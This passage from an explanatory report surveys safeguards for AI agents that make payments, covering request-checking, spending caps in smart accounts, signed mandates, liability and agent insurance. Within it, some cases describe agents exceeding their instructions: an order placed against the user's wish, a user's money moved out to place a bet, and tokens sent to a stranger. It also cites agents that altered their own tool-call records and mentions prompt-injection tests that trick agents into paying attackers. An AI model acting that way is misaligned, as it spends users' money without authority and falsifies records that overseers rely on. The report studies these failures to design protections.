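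Some newer designs require a mathematical or cryptographic proof that an action follows the rules. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines an Ethereum standard for wallets that execute a transaction only with a proof that it complies with the owner's policy. Under *ERC-8354* (2026), a related proposal that keeps the policy private, the agent cannot act while the service that checks the policy is unreachable, which the proposal lists as an unsolved practical problem.

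*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to prove before each action that the agreed rules will still hold. A small program checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it. The rules apply at every instant, so a rule to keep 200 USDC would forbid an agent from selling all its USDC and then buying 200 back. The paper acknowledges that enforcement can't fix an agreement that contains the wrong rules.

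### Comparing the transaction with the original request

Every check described so far can pass even when the constraints are wrong. Suppose a user with 12,000 USDC asks to sell 1,000, and the model writes 10,000 in the constraints. All the fields are present, the constraints are consistent, the simulated trade sells exactly 10,000 at a fair price, and the hash matches. Ghosh's loss rule wouldn't help either, because the user receives ETH of nearly equal value. The rule would also allow a payment of $10,000 instead of the intended $1,000 if the recipient were approved with a $20,000 cap. Ghosh acknowledges that even a correct proof offers weak protection when the policy is weak.

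Catching this mistake requires comparing the transaction with the user's own words. Yao, Jagannath and colleagues presented a system for this in *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security*, at a workshop of the computer security conference NDSS in February 2026. In their example, a user asks to sell 1,500 USDC for at least 0.50 WETH. If the proposed transaction sets the minimum at 0.48 WETH, the exchange will accept it, but the user could receive 0.02 WETH less than the minimum they asked for.

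The system, Arbiter, divides the comparison into small checks. It first extracts the tokens, amounts, deadline and other details from the request and the transaction. Fixed rules are used to check details such as address formats and decimal places, while GPT-4o is used to check meaning, such as whether the whole transaction fits the request. Some checks depend on the results of others. If a critical check fails, for instance because the token is wrong, Arbiter rejects the transaction without running the rest. It also reports which checks failed and why.

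Yao and colleagues tested Arbiter on INTENT-TX-18K, a dataset they built from Ethereum transactions made in June 2025. They sampled 2,000 transactions each from CoW Protocol, Uniswap and the lending protocol Compound. A language model wrote a matching request for each one, copying every number exactly. The researchers then made faulty versions by changing one detail at a time, such as the token or the deadline. After filtering, the dataset had 4,500 request-transaction pairs that Arbiter should accept and 13,500 that it should reject.

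The table shows how often Arbiter and three simpler methods were right. The last column covers transactions that were technically valid but contradicted the request.

| Method | Matching transactions accepted: Compound, CoW, Uniswap | Contradictory transactions rejected: Compound, CoW, Uniswap |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 99.56%, 90.57%, 99.90% | 95.52%, 94.67%, 99.95% |
| Fixed rules only | 67.52%, 51.23%, 96.20% | 35.84%, 91.80%, 48.18% |
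| GPT-4o, one prompt | 61.48%, 28.89%, 86.26% | 85.96%, 74.59%, 100% |
| GPT-4o, five prompts in sequence | 66.16%, 92.42%, 70.60% | 71.60%, 49.39%, 100% |

Across all types of fault, Arbiter's accuracy was 97.38% on Compound, 96.20% on CoW Protocol and 99.85% on Uniswap. The methods that used only GPT-4o scored between 60% and 73%, which is lower than the 75% a program would have scored on the full dataset by rejecting everything. Asking GPT-4o several questions in sequence didn't reliably help, because an early mistake about a decimal place or an address could cause errors in later steps. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may need less help from fixed rules.

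Arbiter wrongly accepted 3.0% of the faulty transactions on Compound, 2.0% on CoW Protocol and 0.1% on Uniswap. Wrongly rejecting good transactions could be a bigger nuisance, because most transactions in a working product are probably correct. If ten of 1,000 proposed CoW Protocol orders were faulty, Arbiter would reject nearly all ten at the measured rates, but also about 93 of the 990 good ones, so about nine in ten rejections would be wrong. The same calculation for Uniswap gives about one wrong rejection for every ten correct ones.

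Arbiter's stated reasons are less reliable than its decisions. For transactions that it should have rejected, its main reason fell into the right broad category 68% to 75% of the time. Yao and colleagues point out that a mismatch can result from labeling the same problem differently. For instance, the dataset may classify a wrong contract address as an attack, while Arbiter classifies it as a technical error.

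The requests in the dataset are also easier to check than most of what people type. One asks to deposit "9.000026 USDC" and keep fees under "0.000325 ETH". Almost every value in the transaction has a counterpart in the text, and human reviewers removed ambiguous cases. The results therefore show that Arbiter can find a discrepancy between two precise descriptions, but they don't show that it can interpret a vague request. Rewriting 500 Compound requests in different styles, while keeping the same numbers, lowered its accuracy to between 91% and 97%.

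Some labels depend on more than whether the transaction matches the request. In one published example, a user asks to withdraw about 9.1 USDC from Compound, send the transaction privately and skip slippage checks. The proposed withdrawal is for the right amount, but the dataset labels the pair adversarial because of how the request is worded. An ordinary user could find that rejection baffling, because withdrawing USDC isn't a trade and has no slippage to check.

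Arbiter takes five to seven seconds per transaction, long enough for a price quote to become outdated. Experts also have to design its checks for each new protocol. A simpler program could catch some of the same errors by extracting the numbers from the request and requiring each one to appear in the transaction after unit conversion. It would block a transaction in which the model had changed 1,000 to 10,000, but it would not help with "half my money", which contains no number to compare.

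### Showing the plan to the user

When a request has several reasonable readings, even a perfect check of the transaction against its wording can't determine which one the user meant. A second model may not help if it interprets the request the same way. When Yao and colleagues took a majority vote among five answers from GPT-4o, overall accuracy rose by about five percentage points on Compound and by less than one on CoW Protocol and Uniswap. Disagreement between different models might be more useful, and the agent could ask the user to clarify when it occurs.

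Only the user can recognize the right reading, so having the agent restate its plan before signing is the best available safeguard. The summary should state the amounts and the resulting balances. If the agent writes "I'll put half your money into ETH", the user will probably agree, because that only repeats the request. If it writes "I'll sell 500 of your 1,000 USDC for about 0.2 ETH. You will have 500 USDC and 0.6 ETH", a user who meant half the whole wallet can see at once that this is wrong.

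Ordinary code should generate the summary from the simulated transaction, because a summary written by the language model can repeat the model's mistake. If Pash's account is right, Lobstar Wilde might have described its transfer as a $300 gift, while a summary calculated from the balances would have shown 52.4 million tokens leaving and none remaining.

A calculated summary can also help users catch errors that comparing the transaction with the request would miss, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. Wallets already show previews for this reason, but none of the tests above measured how often people notice a mistake in one, and the habit of clicking "yes" is a good reason to doubt that they reliably do.

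Reading summaries also takes time. Suppose one transaction in 100 is wrong, each summary takes ten seconds to read, and the user notices half the errors. The user catches an average of one mistake per 200 transactions, which takes about 33 minutes of reading. That is worth doing if a typical mistake costs 500 USDC, but not if it costs 2 USDC. Ciliberto and colleagues note that having to approve every action would defeat much of the purpose of delegation.

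A wallet could interrupt the user less often by asking for confirmation only when the payment is large, the recipient is new, or two reasonable readings of the instruction lead to very different balances. Labeling each value with its source would also help, because a summary could then list the model's guesses first and leave out details that hardly affect the result, such as the exact deadline. This is risky because the software chooses what to leave out, and it won't flag a second reading that the model failed to detect. Requiring confirmation for every payment above a fixed amount doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

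## Which mistakes do spending limits stop?

Software can enforce a rule such as "spend at most 900 USDC a day" without knowing what the user meant. The rule therefore still caps spending if the model misreads the request and every earlier check misses the error. But it doesn't stop a mistake that keeps spending within the limit.

### How a smart account refuses a payment

A smart account's code carries out each payment, so it can require more than a valid signature. The owner might register a session key that lets the agent spend up to 900 USDC a day, in only two tokens, until the key expires at the end of Friday. The code tracks spending under that key and rejects any signed payment that breaks one of these rules, no matter what the model wrote.

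The dominant standard for smart accounts is ERC-4337, which Buterin, Weiss and colleagues (2021) first published as *EIP-4337*. The agent's software sends a signed operation to a shared contract, the entry point, which calls the account's validation function. If validation fails, the entry point skips the operation. Otherwise, it calls the account again to execute the operation. The entry point has run on Ethereum since March 1, 2023, according to Alchemy's *What is account abstraction*.

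Validation can't cover every rule. Under the 2021 draft, validation code can't read the time or the changing state of other contracts, because either could differ between a trial run and the real one. But a daily cap depends on the time, a cap in dollars depends on a price, and a rule to keep 200 USDC depends on a balance in the USDC contract. Under that draft, the account has to check these rules during execution. It can still cancel the payment then, but the user pays the network fee anyway.

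A user with an ordinary account can get similar protection without moving to a new address. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lets such an account adopt a contract's code. Ethereum activated the change in May 2025, according to *ACP-209* (Buttolph, Schlosberg and colleagues). EIP-7702 gives examples of keys that can spend tokens but not ETH, use only one application, or spend up to 1% of the balance a day. The adopted code has to provide these keys, according to Fluent's developer guide, also titled *EIP-7702*. That code has unrestricted access to the account, so Buterin and colleagues want wallets to audit it closely.

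Under EIP-7702, an account's original private key keeps full control of the account. Whoever holds it can still sign ordinary transactions and can remove the code that enforces the spending limit. An agent with this key could therefore bypass the limit, so it should hold only a session key.

### A cap of 900 USDC a day

The wallet from the earlier examples holds 1,000 USDC and 0.4 ETH, with ETH at 2,500 USDC. A cap of 900 USDC a day has a different effect on three mistakes an agent might make with it:

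| Request | What the agent tries to do | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| "Swap all 1,000 USDC and keep 200 USDC" | Ignores the reserve and sells 1,000 USDC | Blocks the sale |
| "Buy 0.4 ETH for at most 800 USDC" | Ignores the maximum and pays 1,000 USDC | Blocks the payment |
| "Put half my money into ETH" | Sells 500 USDC, although the user meant half of the whole wallet and no trade was necessary | Allows the sale |

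The cap stops the first two mistakes only because they exceed 900 USDC. If the agent retried with 900 USDC after the rejection, the account would accept the trade. The user would then have 100 USDC left instead of 200, or would have paid 900 USDC for 0.36 ETH despite setting a maximum of 800. A minimum balance of 200 USDC would protect the reserve. For the purchase, the session key could have an 800 USDC cap that applies only to this task.

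No cap solves the third problem. A cap of 400 USDC would block the unwanted sale, but it would also block the same sale for a user who did mean half of the dollars.

Caps also block transactions that users want. Someone who really does want to sell all 1,000 USDC has to raise the limit or wait until the next day. A lower cap causes more of these interruptions, while a higher one allows a larger loss. The possible loss also depends on how soon somebody notices:

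maximum loss = the smaller of the balance and (daily cap × number of days)

A cap of 900 USDC per day on a wallet holding 10,000 USDC limits the loss to 2,700 USDC if the user stops the agent after three daily periods, but only if the cap counts every way money can leave the account.

### What other rules add

A smart account can combine several rules, and each one catches a different kind of error.

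| Rule | A mistake it stops | A mistake it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per transaction | One payment with an extra zero | Ten payments that each fit under the cap |
| Cap per day | A long series of repeated payments | The same series spread over several days |
| Minimum balance | Spending the user's reserve | A bad trade with the rest of the money |
| List of permitted tokens | Buying an unlisted token that shares a symbol with a listed one | Buying the wrong one of two listed tokens |
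| List of permitted recipients | Sending money to a mistyped address | Sending the wrong amount to a listed address |
| Expiry time | A trade by an agent the user forgot about months ago | Any mistake before the expiry |
| Human approval above a threshold | A large misreading that the user notices | A small one, or a large one that the user approves out of habit |
| Revocation | Further payments after the user notices a problem | Payments that have already gone through |

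A list of approved recipients would probably have stopped the most expensive known mistake, in which the agent Lobstar Wilde sent 52.4 million tokens to a stranger. It would also have stopped the $300 gift the agent apparently meant to send, so such a list suits a trading agent better than one meant to pay new people. In Cobo's first case, a list would have stopped the agent from moving a user's money to an outside address to place a bet. It would not have helped in the second case, because the agent sent 0.2 SOL instead of 0.1 to the right exchange.

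Human approval can catch the ambiguous request that the cap misses. With a threshold of 400 USDC, the account would hold the 500 USDC sale until the user confirmed it. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* gives a sample policy that sets a daily limit of 10 USDC and requires manual approval for anything above it. The threshold should apply to the day's total. Otherwise, an agent that splits a trade into two swaps of 250 USDC, perhaps just to get a better price, would avoid approval.

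Products differ in how much people review an agent's transactions. Mao and colleagues distinguish "supervised" agents, which carry out pre-approved kinds of transaction while people approve the exceptions, from "delegated" agents, whose work people review only periodically. After a periodic review, people can still revoke the agent's permission to spend, but it is too late to stop the payments they reviewed.

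The owner revokes an agent's access by removing its session key from the account. An owner using EIP-7702 can also clear the adopted code, which disables every session key that depends on it. Either change is a transaction, so a payment already submitted may go through first.

### Losses that stay within the limits

A cap counted in tokens can be too loose for one token and too tight for another. A limit of 1,000 tokens allows a payment of $1,000 in USDC, $2.5 million in WETH or, at the price reported for Lobstar Wilde's transfer, about $8 in LOBSTAR. Separate caps for each token help until prices change. A cap in dollars adjusts to price changes but needs a price feed, and a faulty feed can allow a payment over the cap or block one under it. A cap on USDC alone does not stop an agent from spending ETH held in the same wallet.

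A percentage cap still allows small losses to add up. An agent that wasted 1% of the balance every day would lose about half of it in 69 days without breaking a 1% limit.

Several permitted transactions can also add up to a result the user wanted to forbid. With a cap of 300 USDC per transaction, four swaps of 250 USDC spend the whole 1,000 USDC. A daily cap that resets at midnight allows a sale of 900 USDC at 11:50 p.m. and another of 100 USDC twenty minutes later. Counting spending over the last 24 hours instead of the calendar day would delay the second sale but not prevent it.

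Xia and colleagues require a permission policy to hold even when an agent combines transactions that the policy allows individually. They cite an audit by the security company Quantstamp of a modular smart account that failed this test. The auditors found that a session key with a token limit could drain the account, because the checks before each call did not account for changes made by earlier calls. In a simplified version of this fault, an account with a 900 USDC cap checks two payments of 600 USDC before recording either, so both pass. The auditors also found that all session keys shared the same permissions, so a key meant for small purchases could have had the powers of one meant for trading.

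Spending caps don't control the price the agent gets. If the agent sells 900 USDC in the small pool from the earlier example, which holds 10,000 USDC and 4 ETH, the user loses about 77 USDC to price impact and the fee. If the minimum output is set to zero, a sandwich attack could make the loss much larger. The cap ensures only that one day's trades can't lose more than 900 USDC. To prevent bad trades within the cap, the account also needs a rule about what it receives in return, such as Ghosh's limit on the value lost in each transaction.

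Token allowances are easier to overlook. An approval moves no money, so a cap that counts only transfers doesn't include it. When the approved contract later takes the tokens, it calls the token's contract directly, so the smart account's code never runs. Removing the session key doesn't cancel the allowance either. If a key grants an unlimited allowance on Thursday and expires on Friday, the allowance remains in place.

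The account can close this gap by counting the whole approved amount as spending. It can also combine the approval and the swap in one transaction, one of the uses Buterin and colleagues had in mind for EIP-7702. To sell 500 USDC, an agent would approve 500, make the swap and set any remaining allowance to zero.

### When the model writes the limit

A limit protects the user from the model's mistakes only if the limit is right. If the user types "don't spend more than 90 USDC a day" and the model enters 900, the account will enforce a limit of 900. Using the wrong number of decimal places might even set the cap at 900 trillion USDC.

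The wording of a limit can also be ambiguous. Many people wouldn't call exchanging USDC for ETH "spending", since they still own something of similar value. If the model interprets the word this way, the cap will apply to purchases but not swaps. "A day" could mean a calendar day or any 24-hour period.

It is safer for the user to enter limits in a form and for ordinary code to convert the units. The form can then show what the limits allow, for example "The agent can sell up to 900 of your 1,000 USDC today." The session key must also have no permission to change its own limits, or the agent could raise the cap when a payment is blocked.

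### Blockchain, wallet provider or prompt

Developers can place a spending limit in the account's code, in the wallet provider's software or in the instructions to the model. Instructions are the easiest to write and can express wishes that no contract could check, such as "avoid anything that looks odd". But they only influence the model, and the wallet will still sign a transaction that breaks them. Some of the trading agents that Barton and colleagues studied treated "up to 33%" as a target, and a rule can disappear from a long conversation.

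A wallet provider that holds part of the key can block a payment. Its software can look up prices, recognize a known exchange and change a rule without a blockchain transaction. But the user has to trust the provider to apply the rules correctly and stay online. The provider also can't stop payments signed with a different key that has access to the same account.

Rules in a smart account don't depend on the provider's servers, and outsiders can inspect the code if the developer publishes it. But these rules cost gas, and a bug can expose the money they were meant to protect. Xia and colleagues cite an evaluation that found vulnerabilities in an average of 10.2% of wallet contracts. They also point out that no existing tool can prove how an agent's permission rules will behave when modules from different developers work together.

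The basic technology for smart accounts is in use, but the standards for agents' permissions are less settled. Of the six standards that Xia and colleagues compared, five were drafts and one was under review. Many drafts already run in live products, but because they are drafts, their details can change and two wallets may interpret the same permission differently.

It seems sensible to put the absolute cap and the recipient list in the smart account, have the provider enforce rules that depend on changing information, and leave preferences in the prompt. A provider's limit is not built into the account itself.

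### Signed mandates for purchases

A merchant that receives an order from an agent can't tell what the customer asked for. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, from AP2, addresses this with mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. A customer who is present approves the finished order. A customer who will be away signs an "open" mandate containing constraints, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one specific order. The merchant checks the order against the constraints, and the company that provides the payment credential checks the payment against them. Both must use ordinary code with predictable results for these checks, even if the merchant uses a language model for other work.

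AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows constraints such as a range of amounts, a list of permitted payees and a total budget for repeated payments. If a customer wants a laptop for at most 800 USDC and the mandate contains that maximum, an order for 1,000 USDC should fail. This limit is more precise than a general cap of 900 USDC a day because it comes from the customer's request.

But the agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the customer wants. If the agent writes 8,000 instead of 800 and the customer signs, the more expensive laptop will pass every later check. The main safeguard is the screen on which the customer signs. AP2 does not allow a language model to run that screen, which reduces the risk that the customer will see a reassuring paraphrase instead of the actual number.

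Total budgets are harder to enforce than limits on a single order, because a merchant doesn't know what the agent has bought elsewhere. Somebody has to keep a running total across all payments. According to Farigate's documentation, its software for verifying AP2 mandates records a mandate's budget and its rules on repeated use but does not yet enforce them, so separate payments could each pass verification and together exceed the budget.

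AP2 is still at an early stage. Mao and colleagues described it in early 2026 as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops authentication standards, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard a design called Verifiable Intent. The group plans to evaluate both and develop its own specifications from them. Lumar's *AP2*, a guide for website owners, still listed adoption as "early pilots" in July. Card companies are working on the same problem through EMVCo, which maintains their technical standards. In October it was developing a way for participants in a card payment to see what the consumer had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

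Systems that only carry agents' payments are further along. One of them, x402, lets a web server request payment before it delivers data. Mao and colleagues report that x402 had early users and that the similar Machine Payments Protocol was running on a live network. Either can deliver a payment quickly without confirming that the user wanted the purchase.

### Checking the purpose on the blockchain

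*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* proposes using a smart contract to check payments against the user's mandate. For example, the user might sign a mandate to buy up to three units of an item at $100 each from a named vendor before a certain date. When the agent tries to pay, the contract checks the user's signature, quantity, price, vendor and date, and rejects the payment if any check fails. In AP2, the merchant and the payment companies make these checks.

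The contract would reliably catch a payment of $400 or one to another vendor. The item and the quantity are harder to verify, because a token transfer shows only that $300 went to the vendor's address. Someone has to enter what the vendor is selling, and the contract can't check whether the entry is true. A rule that limits spending to "cloud services" would similarly have to be written as a list of addresses.

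This system is only a design, and the paper assesses its security by reasoning through possible threats, with no reported trial involving users or real payments. The paper says an agent could still do something undesirable within its permitted scope, and recommends careful mandates to reduce that risk.

### Does ERC-8004 limit what agents spend?

Two surveys disagree about ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for AI agents. Mao and colleagues say it provides spending limits and ways to revoke an agent's authority. Xia and colleagues describe it as a set of registries for identity, reputation and validation.

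The standard's own text supports Xia and colleagues. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) defined three registries that record an agent's identity, its clients' feedback and whether anyone had checked its work. It treated payments as a separate matter. Ethereum's later text of the standard also leaves payments out and contains no spending limits. Its revocation function only lets clients withdraw their own feedback about an agent. A September 2026 guide still described the same three registries (Singh, 2026).

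Users could check these registries before choosing an agent, much as they might read reviews of a shop. An agent's entry can include its wallet address, but the registry does not control what that wallet spends.

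## Who bears the loss, and can the mistake be proved afterwards?

Once a mistaken payment has passed every check and limit, the user can only try to recover the money from somebody else, which usually means proving what went wrong. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example from ordinary shopping. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the payment service of the charge, and the agent's provider of the instruction. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction.

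The agent could place the order because the user had given it access to the account, perhaps weeks earlier. The retailer received a valid access token and couldn't see that this task excluded buying anything. Session keys create the same problem. A signature from a key with a 900 USDC limit proves that the agent could make the payment, but not that the user asked for it.

### Records that could settle a dispute

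Suppose a user with 12,000 USDC asks an agent to sell 1,000 USDC for ETH, and the agent sells 10,000. Five records would help show where the mistake happened.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The user's original words | Whether the user typed 1,000 or 10,000 |
| The derived constraints | Whether the model changed the amount when it translated the request |
| The user's approvals | Whether the user accepted a sale of 10,000 or only gave the agent general permission to trade |
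| The simulation | Whether the software had calculated the resulting balances before the wallet signed |
| The signed transaction | What the wallet authorized |

If the user typed 1,000 and the constraints contain 10,000, the model mistranslated the request. If the constraints also contain 1,000, the error came later, when the software built the transaction. Responsibility is harder to assign if the model made the mistake but the user approved a screen that showed 10,000.

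The signed transaction is public, but the wallet provider or the agent's provider usually keeps the other records. The user may therefore have to ask for evidence from the company they are claiming against.

Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record that binds the user's account, the agent and the task to specific limits. Every request would include a random task reference, which each company involved would store. The retailer would check the limits before charging the user. Google's AP2 mandates provide some of this evidence, but Luitel points out that AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep their records.

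Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the records. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changes to old entries can be detected. The log also stores the model version and the data the model received, which would show, for instance, whether an agent was given the wrong balance or misread the right one. But the log can't show a payment that bypassed the recording software. Rhodes and Kang work for a company that develops this technology, and they have tested only a preliminary prototype.

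The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

### Card and bank payments

In the United States, Regulation E limits a customer's liability for unauthorized electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments. That protection may not apply when the customer has given someone else access. SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* quotes the official interpretation, which gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The customer is fully liable unless they have told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

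In June, the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI agents and considered it largely settled whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. In January, however, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warned that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but said it was uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, notes that Regulation E also treats an "incorrect" transfer as an error for which a bank can be liable. A customer might argue this after an agent pays the wrong amount, although the bank could reply that it correctly carried out the instruction it received.

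Credit card customers may have more options, because they can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin notes that the merchant, not the bank, usually bears the loss in such cases. But the payment itself arguably counts as authorized even if the agent exceeded its instructions, because actual, implied or apparent authority is enough under Regulation Z.

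Business payment orders and all wire transfers fall under state law. If a bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorized.

American Express plans to protect customers against agents' purchasing errors, going further than the law requires. It announced the protection on April 14, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover US credit card purchases that deviate from the customer's authenticated instructions. The agent must be registered and send those instructions to American Express. Where possible, the customer must first try to return the purchase. Claims based on subjective words such as "best" may not qualify.

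A customer can also make a claim against the agent's provider, but Goodwin finds that US payment law does not settle those disputes. Courts would have to apply general legal principles case by case, considering what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Visa requires providers of agent payments to verify users' instructions and preserve records. Compliance can protect a provider from Visa's penalties but does not prevent a customer from suing.

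### Custodial wallets

With a custodial wallet, a company holds the private key for the customer. This resembles a bank account, and the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* may cover it, because its definition of a financial institution includes any organization that holds a consumer's account, not just a bank. But the Consumer Bankers Association warns that federal protections may not apply to some or all cryptocurrency transactions. Even if they do, the company could argue that the customer authorized the payment by connecting the agent.

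Providers' terms give customers little protection. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes* (August 2026) reports that Coinbase for Agents customers take full responsibility for their trading activity. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades by connected agents, although its support staff can compare an agent's actions with the instructions it was given. That comparison could help prove a mistake, but it doesn't entitle the customer to a refund.

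Insurance for US brokerage accounts doesn't compensate someone whose agent made an unwanted trade at a solvent brokerage. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a brokerage fails and customers' assets go missing.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, warned in December 2025 that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". An agent that stays under its spending cap has not exceeded its actual authority, even if it makes a trade the user never intended. FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later FINRA article, repeats the warning and states that it creates no new legal requirements.

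FINRA's guidance is for brokerages, and a company that only makes wallet software may not be one. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that US lawmakers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2026 to clarify when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser. British rules have a similar gap. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in June 2026 that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Forkast.

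### Wallets whose key the user holds

If the user holds the private key, no institution holds the account, so the user's only options are to ask the recipient to return the money or to make a claim against the agent's provider. But the recipient may be anonymous, and someone who builds and runs their own agent, as Lobstar Wilde's creator did, may have no provider to claim against.

A provider's contract may also limit how much a customer can recover. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 business terms in which OpenAI and Anthropic capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a business that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 of a $10,000 loss, even if it proved the provider was at fault.

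### How Verifiable Agent Insurance pays a claim

Cheng Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose Verifiable Agent Insurance (VAI), in which an agent's provider sets money aside before anything goes wrong. The provider promises that its agent will not do specific things, such as pay anyone outside an approved list or exceed a maximum payment. It writes each promise as a program that checks the agent's records, and deposits money in a smart contract. The contract stores a hash of the program, so the provider can't quietly change the promise later.

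Recording software logs the agent's tool calls and any permissions the user gives during each session. After every entry, it sends the user a signed hash of the log so far, which the user can use to prove that someone later changed or deleted an entry. The precaution is reasonable, since Cheng Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of AI agents involved in a hacking incident, which found that the agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

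A user who notices a broken promise files a claim and puts down a deposit. The provider then has three days to send the records to an independent verifier, who compares them with the signed hashes and runs the program that checks the promise. If the program finds a violation, or the records are missing or altered, the contract pays the user and returns the deposit. Otherwise, the provider receives the deposit.

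The payout is a fixed amount and may differ greatly from the user's loss. In one published example, it is 0.1 ETH, or $250 at 2,500 USDC per ETH. The user would receive that amount whether the mistake cost $10 or $9,000. A user can also claim only once for each promise in a session, so ten bad payments could result in a single payout.

### What the VAI test measured

The researchers checked VAI's promises against recorded runs from three existing tests of AI agents. AgentDojo contains attempts to trick agents into actions such as sending money to an attacker. τ³-bench covers customer service for an airline and a retailer, and ClawsBench covers office work. Three language models labeled each τ³-bench and ClawsBench run, and the researchers used the majority label. People checked 30 runs from each of these two tests and agreed with the label on 27 for τ³-bench and 24 for ClawsBench.

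VAI initially detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained violations. It often failed because the user's permission appeared only in ordinary conversation, which the checking program couldn't interpret. The researchers then changed the software for τ³-bench and ClawsBench so that agents recorded permissions and other relevant facts as labeled data, and the overall detection rate rose to 79.8%.

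| Test | Runs with a violation | Detected with original records | Detected with explicit records | False alarms with explicit records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not changed | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 5 of 51 |

The overall detection rate is too optimistic for honest mistakes, because more than half of the violations were successful attacks in AgentDojo. In the other two tests combined, the rate rose from 18% to 59%, which still left about two in five runs with a violation undetected. None of the tests measured how well VAI would detect a misread request to a cryptocurrency wallet.

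False alarms could make providers pay for actions that users wanted. In one AgentDojo task, a user gave the agent his or her wife's email address and asked it to send her hotel details. VAI flagged the email because the address wasn't on the structured list of permitted recipients. A check based on a similar promise for wallets could flag a payment to a new address even though the user had typed that address into the conversation.

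A dishonest provider could deliberately break its own promise, claim the payout through another account and empty the reserve before real customers file claims. Customers can inspect the reserve before a session, but it could be empty by the time they need it. This problem is more serious than the fees and delay, which are unlikely to be the main obstacle. A session cost less than one cent in blockchain fees, and recording added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call.

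### How ARS would price and pay claims

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different arrangement, the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), in which an underwriter sells protection for a particular job. The user and the service provider first sign an agreement that defines the task and what counts as success. The provider's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator has checked the result. If the job needs the user's own money, the underwriter can offer to cover that money too.

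The underwriter quotes a premium and may require the provider to deposit collateral. If the user or the provider refuses these terms, the job can go ahead only if the user explicitly accepts the full risk. After a covered failure, the user files a claim with evidence of the loss. The underwriter pays the loss, up to the agreed limit, and the provider may lose its collateral.

In the simulation by Wenyue Hua and colleagues, the premium is:

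premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here p is the estimated probability of failure, M is the amount at risk, D is the provider's collateral, and λ is a markup for costs, profit and unexpectedly large losses. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 USDC, the provider deposits 2,000, the estimated failure rate is 1%, and λ is 0.25. The premium is then 0.01 × 8,000 × 1.25 = 100 USDC. If the true failure rate is 3%, the underwriter should expect to pay out an average of 240 USDC per job while collecting only 100.

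The simulation included 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no markup on the premium (λ = 0), users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market without underwriting, but the underwriter went insolvent. With a markup that doubled the premium (λ = 1), users bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their average loss was 24% lower than without underwriting.

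These figures illustrate the tradeoff but don't predict what real wallet insurance would cost. The failure rates were assumed rather than measured, and every failed job lost the whole amount, whereas a misread swap usually costs much less.

ARS can also miss a mistake in the agreement itself. If a user asks to exchange $10 and the assistant writes $100 into the agreement, the evaluator checks the result against $100. Unless the user notices before signing, the wrong transaction can count as a success and leave the user with no valid claim.

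### When the records are complete but the words are ambiguous

Even perfect records can't settle every dispute. A user might type "put half my money into ETH" and mean half of the whole wallet, while the agent takes it to mean half of the dollars. The records can prove what the user typed and how the agent interpreted it, but both readings are reasonable.

Missing conditions cause similar disagreements. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight matching all of the user's stated requirements, but with only an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. A trader could likewise argue that no one would knowingly accept a 9% loss to price impact, even if the request contained no limit.

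VAI avoids these disputes by covering only promises that a program can check, and American Express may exclude subjective instructions. These limits make claims easier to decide but leave users without help when a request is unclear. A fair rule might hold the provider responsible if its agent acted on an ambiguous request without first showing the user the resulting balances. A user who saw and approved those balances would have a much weaker claim.

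### Careless delegation and private records

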